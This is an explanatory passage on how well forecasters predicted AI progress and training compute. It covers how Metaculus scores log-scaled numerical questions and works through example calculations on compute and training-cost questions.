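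Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models achieved on three tests, and 2.3% to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The experts gave 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. The experts' total log score was 4.2 points higher, which means that they gave the four results together 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, if the results were independent. The results clearly weren't independent, because language models in general improved faster than either group had expected, so the lead is better read as one correct judgement about AI than as four.

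Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Anyone who offers a distribution for training compute should therefore also score a trend line for comparison, using hindcast errors to set its width.

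Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with any particular view of long-term risk, so a good record on forecasts for 2024 is little help in choosing between forecasts for 2100.

### How Metaculus scores log-scaled questions

On Metaculus, a forecaster enters a numerical prediction by shaping a probability curve over a range that the question's author sets. If the question is log-scaled, moving the curve a fixed distance along the axis multiplies its median by a fixed factor.

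Metaculus uses a log score based on the curve's density at the outcome. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that the site limits how sharp a curve can be, so that nobody can earn an enormous score by putting all their probability on one value. Metaculus also considered scores that use the whole distribution, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It sees an advantage in these scores because they give credit for probability placed near the outcome, which the log score does not.

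The site reports two versions, both multiplied by 100. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat curve over the question's range, which is a log-uniform distribution if the question is log-scaled. The Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts. If the question's author widens the range by several orders of magnitude, the flat curve becomes lower everywhere and Baseline scores rise, even though the forecasts are no better. Peer scores are therefore safer for comparing people on questions with different ranges.

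#### Two resolved questions

In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the community's median for one date was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). Its middle 50% ran from 7,700 to 37,300, a factor of 2.2 either side of the median. The outcome was 13,500, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the median was too high by a factor of 1.3. The probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, u, was about 0.42.

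On the question about the most expensive run, the Metaculus median was $128 million and the middle 50% ran from $60 million to $214 million. The outcome was $178 million, which is 1.4 times the median and gives a u of about 0.67. The Metaculus median was much closer than the superforecasters' $35 million, but Metaculus had an advantage because people there can update their forecasts until a question closes.

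When only quantiles are available, the weighted interval score approximates the CRPS. In Bosse and colleagues' version, each quantile q with probability τ below it contributes 2 × (1(y ≤ q) − τ) × (q − y), where 1(y ≤ q) is 1 if the outcome y is at or below q and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average contribution. Using the three quartiles in base-10 logarithms, the score is 0.147 OOM for the compute question and 0.140 OOM for the cost question, so the two forecasts were about equally good. Without the logarithms, the scores are 6,100 petaFLOPS-days and $42 million, which can't be compared because they are in different units.

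The community forecast improved on a flat curve by more on the compute question (a Baseline score of 26.7, compared with 18.0 on cost), but it improved on individual forecasters by more on the cost question (a Peer score of 65.4, compared with 24.5 on compute).

Later dates on the compute question resolved at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, a tenfold rise. For two open dates, the Metaculus medians are 6 million and 72 million petaFLOPS-days, or about 5 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If we treat each forecast as log-normal, the quartiles imply a log-spread of 0.5 OOM for the forecast that resolved at 13,500, and 1.2 and 1.6 OOM for the two open dates. The community is therefore widening its intervals for more distant dates, as it should, but two resolved forecasts are too few to tell whether it is widening them enough.

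#### Where the scoring stops

A question's range also limits what its score can test. Metaculus scores an outcome beyond either bound as a yes-or-no question, using only the total probability the forecaster placed past that bound. The question with the 13,500 outcome had an upper bound of a million petaFLOPS-days, and the community put 0.8% above it. The community would have received the same score for an outcome of 1.1 million as for one of 100 million. Two forecasters who each put 0.8% above the bound would also have received equal scores for such an outcome, even if one had used a power-law tail and the other a log-normal tail.

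The questions that have resolved are also not a random sample of those that Metaculus asked. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The full set, commissioned in 2019, covered periods from six months to more than six years, and the longest had not yet ended. If questions ask when something will happen and resolve as soon as it does, those with early outcomes resolve first. An early track record on such questions will make forecasters seem to have predicted dates that were too late, even if their distributions were right.
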